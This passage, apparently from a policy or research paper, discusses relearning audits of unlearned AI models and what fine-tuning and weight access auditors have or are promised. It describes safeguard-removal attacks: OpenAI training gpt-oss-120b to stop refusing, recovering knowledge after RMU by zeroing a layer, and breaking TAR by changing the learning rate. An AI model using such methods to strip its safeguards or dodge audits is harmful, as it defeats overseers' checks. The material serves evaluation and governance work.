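Goyal and colleagues don't fine-tune the audited model in any of their three case studies. Their highest level of access lets the auditor read a model's activations, and they leave access to weights and training data for future work. Their results therefore don't show whether extra trials or better data could make up for a managed API's restrictions in a relearning audit.

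The same method could answer that question. A researcher would need a set of open models, some known to retain the knowledge after unlearning and others known never to have had it. Access would range from the settings of a managed API to those of a low-level training API to the weights themselves. The data would be unrelated text, related public text, or part of the forget set, and compute would be the number of trials, up to 40. The researcher would record the recovery fraction and the sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate for each combination, then repeat some runs on a real service to check the imitated API access.

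With 20 models that hold the knowledge and 10 that don't, this comes to 30 × 3 × 3 × 40 = 10,800 fine-tuning runs, compared with 6,720 in *TamperBench*. The trials with fewer runs use subsets of the 40, so they need no additional runs. A well-funded laboratory could afford this many runs on models of up to eight billion parameters.

The result could change what auditors ask for. If 40 trials on a managed API with part of the forget set worked as well as 10 trials on the weights with public text, a provider that refuses to share its weights could instead exempt the auditor from data screening. If recovery through the managed API stayed low however many trials the auditor ran, the provider would have to offer a less restrictive service or the weights.

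## What access auditors have been given or promised

Outside evaluators of closed frontier models often don't have enough access to run a relearning attack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often limit evaluators to black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading the replies.

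Evaluators also get little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a managed API, the 180-job search with three training sets would take about 45 hours, and repeating it on a control model would bring the total to about 90. The auditor could finish within a week only by running jobs day and night and making few mistakes.

### Where proposals place fine-tuning

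Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. Level 1 is black-box access. Level 2, grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals and what they call "unfiltered fine-tuning" on the evaluator's own data. Level 3, white-box access, adds full access to activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune with a custom loss function.

Evaluators don't need to hold the weights for either of the higher levels. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can offer even white-box tools through an API, keeping the parameters on their own servers, or let evaluators work on site. A low-level training API would therefore provide the deepest kind of fine-tuning on their list. A managed API would reach level 2 only if the provider stopped filtering the training data. Their definition of "unfiltered" doesn't mention checks on the finished model or its answers, but an audit of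 hazardous knowledge would need the provider to lift those too.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. A level 1 audit relies on black-box access and takes from a few weeks to a few months. Level 2 requires grey-box access, and level 3 requires white-box access, which the paper defines as including full visibility into the weights. An appendix lists fine-tuning "through supervised learning, reinforcement learning, or custom loss functions" as one type of access, but doesn't assign it to a level.

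*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google, starts from Charnock and colleagues' access levels. It distinguishes reading a model's internals from changing them.

| Proposal | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Custom loss | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Level 2 of 3 | Level 3 | Not listed |
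| Brundage and colleagues | No level given | No level given | Visible from level 3 of 4 |
| Hurel and colleagues | Level 2 of 3 | Not listed separately | Readable and editable at level 3 |

The right to edit weights matters for a relearning audit. Hu and colleagues recovered most of the written answers from an RMU model only after setting one corrupted layer to zero. An auditor could make that edit under Hurel and colleagues' level 3, but probably not through an API that offers only a custom loss.

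The proposals ask for less than their top levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company could therefore meet the minimum without letting any outsider train its model. Charnock and colleagues consider their level 2 "clearly within reach" today, but say outside evaluators have not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

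The AI Evaluator Forum recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. That rule is sensible when the only attackers are customers, but auditors worried about stolen weights need a different one, because it doesn't cover models that the public can't fine-tune. The number of such models is growing as OpenAI withdraws its public fine-tuning service.

### When the developer runs the attack

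Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its own staff attacked the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker they imitated as a skilled group with strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars. The group could continue training gpt-oss but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

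The team used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's internal training system. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from sources including WMDP's biology and chemistry sets, OpenAI's internal datasets, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

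The tuned biology model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

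This was a test of dangerous capability rather than a relearning audit. Training on WMDP questions and allowing a browser were reasonable ways to make the model as dangerous as possible, but they made it impossible to tell recovered knowledge from new knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini bears more directly on removed knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but had not made the same cuts for o4-mini. After the same training to reduce refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the cuts seem to have had little effect. The researchers add that training gpt-oss on the filtered documents might still have made it more capable, but they didn't test this.

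The developer can use any configuration in *W*, including full fine-tuning with control over every setting. But it decides how hard to search, and a company that wants to release a model benefits if the attack fails. OpenAI's researchers collected the data, ran the training and chose most of the tests. SecureBio took part in the external tests, and SecureBio, the evaluation organization METR and Daniel Kang are thanked in the paper for feedback. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI published only a general description of the training, and it kept the tuned weights private. Readers can criticize the design, but they can't check whether a better attack was available.

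For gpt-oss, outsiders can make up for some of this by running their own attacks on the published weights. They couldn't do that with a closed model, so an outside reviewer would need more control over the test, such as choosing some of the training data and settings, keeping the held-out questions secret until training ends, and adding a control model whose identity the developer's testers don't know.

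### What European rules provide

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional and that they may use other means. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

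The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names fine-tuning as a test method. Appendix 3.2 lists it as a way to bring out a model's full capabilities and requires companies to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario under study. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of safeguards under adversarial pressure and gives "fine-tuning attacks" as an example.

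The access terms are vaguer. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams get "adequate access", which includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) and versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. The list ends with "other technical details" but mentions neither fine-tuning nor weights. Appendix 3.5 applies the same terms to independent outside evaluators. Companies don't need to use outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified.

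Someone with only the listed items could read the model's internals but not train it. An evaluator with gradients could probably run the soft-token attack, which produces false alarms, but not a relearning attack.

An auditor still has a good argument for fine-tuning access. The same appendix covers outside evaluators' tests, and it tells companies to match the methods of likely attackers. If those attackers could fine-tune the model, an evaluator who can't would not meet that standard. But the company can reply that its own staff did the fine-tuning, as at OpenAI, and the Code doesn't clearly rule this out.

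After release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe. Companies can provide this "through an API, on-premise access (including transport), access via Signatory-provided hardware", or by publishing the weights. The Code allows any of the four, so it doesn't entitle an auditor to a copy of the weights.

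The Code also requires a safety margin in decisions about acceptable risk, and lists "under-elicitation of model evaluations" as one uncertainty the margin should cover. A relearning audit through a restricted service is a clear case of under-elicitation. The shortfall measured in calibration runs on open models would be a natural basis for setting the margin.

Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate models itself or through independent experts. It can request access through APIs or other suitable technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention fine-tuning or weights, though those technical means could cover both. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include access to models, took effect on 2 August 2026.

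### Why developers keep the weights

The strongest reason to withhold weights is that a developer can't take them back. The developer can close an account or shut down an API, but stolen weights can be copied indefinitely. Hurel and colleagues list theft among seven security risks of outside access, along with stolen login details and access that outlasts the evaluation. They also note that state-sponsored thieves may target evaluators.

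Relearning audits add a risk because nobody knows beforehand whether the unlearned model still holds the hazardous knowledge. If the attack succeeds, the auditor's computers will contain a model that can explain what the developer tried to remove. A small organization with ordinary security would be a poor place to keep that model.

European rules also make weights harder to share. Until a company publishes a model's weights, the Code requires it to keep track of every stored copy, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage. Models less capable than one already available for download are exempt. An auditor holding a closed frontier model's weights would probably need security close to the developer's.

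These arguments are strongest for models that will stay closed. If the developer plans to publish the weights within weeks, it gives up much less by sharing them early. But a bad audit result might lead it to cancel the release, and it would then want no copies outside the company. Letting the auditor train the model on the developer's own computers would avoid this problem and still allow every kind of attack.

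An API also leaks some information. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that an evaluator who sees token probabilities can work out a model's size, and that someone with access to gradients might be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. A training API can reduce this risk by keeping the gradients on its servers and returning only the loss.

Developers can also limit how much text an auditor extracts without hindering the audit. The 28,680 answers in the 40-trial search would come to about 11 megabytes at 100 tokens each. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times as much. Frontier models are probably far larger.

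In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. In a relearning audit, the developer could read the held-out questions as they arrive and make the model forget those particular facts before the next audit. The Code forbids companies from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without express permission.

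Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden even from its owner, could enforce such a rule. According to Brundage and colleagues, the non-profit OpenMined has tested an enclave-based system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use.

### Four arrangements between public access and handing over the weights

Developers can choose among several arrangements that keep the weights in their possession.

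| Arrangement | Restrictions that remain | What it exposes the developer to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | The provider's adapter, loss and learning-rate schedule; data screening; checks on tuned models and answers | Little beyond the risks it already accepts from customers |
| Account exempt from data moderation | The same adapter, loss and schedule; later checks, unless the exemption covers them | A tuned model that may give hazardous answers; theft of the auditor's login |
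| Low-level training API for auditors | Usually the adapter type and maximum rank; no direct edits to weights | The same risks, plus possible leaks about the model's design and the cost of building the service |
| Training on the developer's premises | Whatever time, computing and supervision the developer imposes | Theft by visitors, exposure of trade secrets, and demands on staff |

An ordinary account gives the auditor the most independence. The provider may not know about the audit, so it has little opportunity to substitute a specially prepared model. But the auditor can test only what the provider sells, and the provider's data screening may reject hazardous training text.

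**An exemption from data moderation** removes that obstacle without any new engineering. The developer can limit the risk with an account that expires automatically and with legal agreements, two of the safeguards Charnock and colleagues describe. But the auditor loses anonymity, so the provider could send the auditor's jobs to a different model. Brundage and colleagues' level 2 audits include statistical comparisons between the audited model and the deployed one, which would make such a swap harder to hide.

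**A low-level training API** would let the auditor change the learning-rate schedule, the decisive setting when Qi and colleagues broke TAR. One company already runs such a service, Tinker, for open-weight models. A developer could build one for a closed model and open it only to approved auditors, but that would take engineering work that the first two arrangements don't require.

Auditors training a model on the developer's premises could do full fine-tuning, edit the weights directly and use any optimizer. The developer would have to supply the computers, including the extra chips that full fine-tuning needs. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators. Being on site doesn't by itself give an evaluator permission to fine-tune, so a relearning audit would need an agreement that covers training runs, computing time and edits to the weights.

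The last arrangement also makes the audit hardest for others to repeat. The auditor leaves without the tuned model, so the public depends on the auditor's report, which makes the right to publish important. For evaluators testing a released model under Measure 3.5, the Code generally stops a company from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5, which covers outside evaluations during the full risk assessment, sets no such limit, so an auditor working on site before a release would have to negotiate one.
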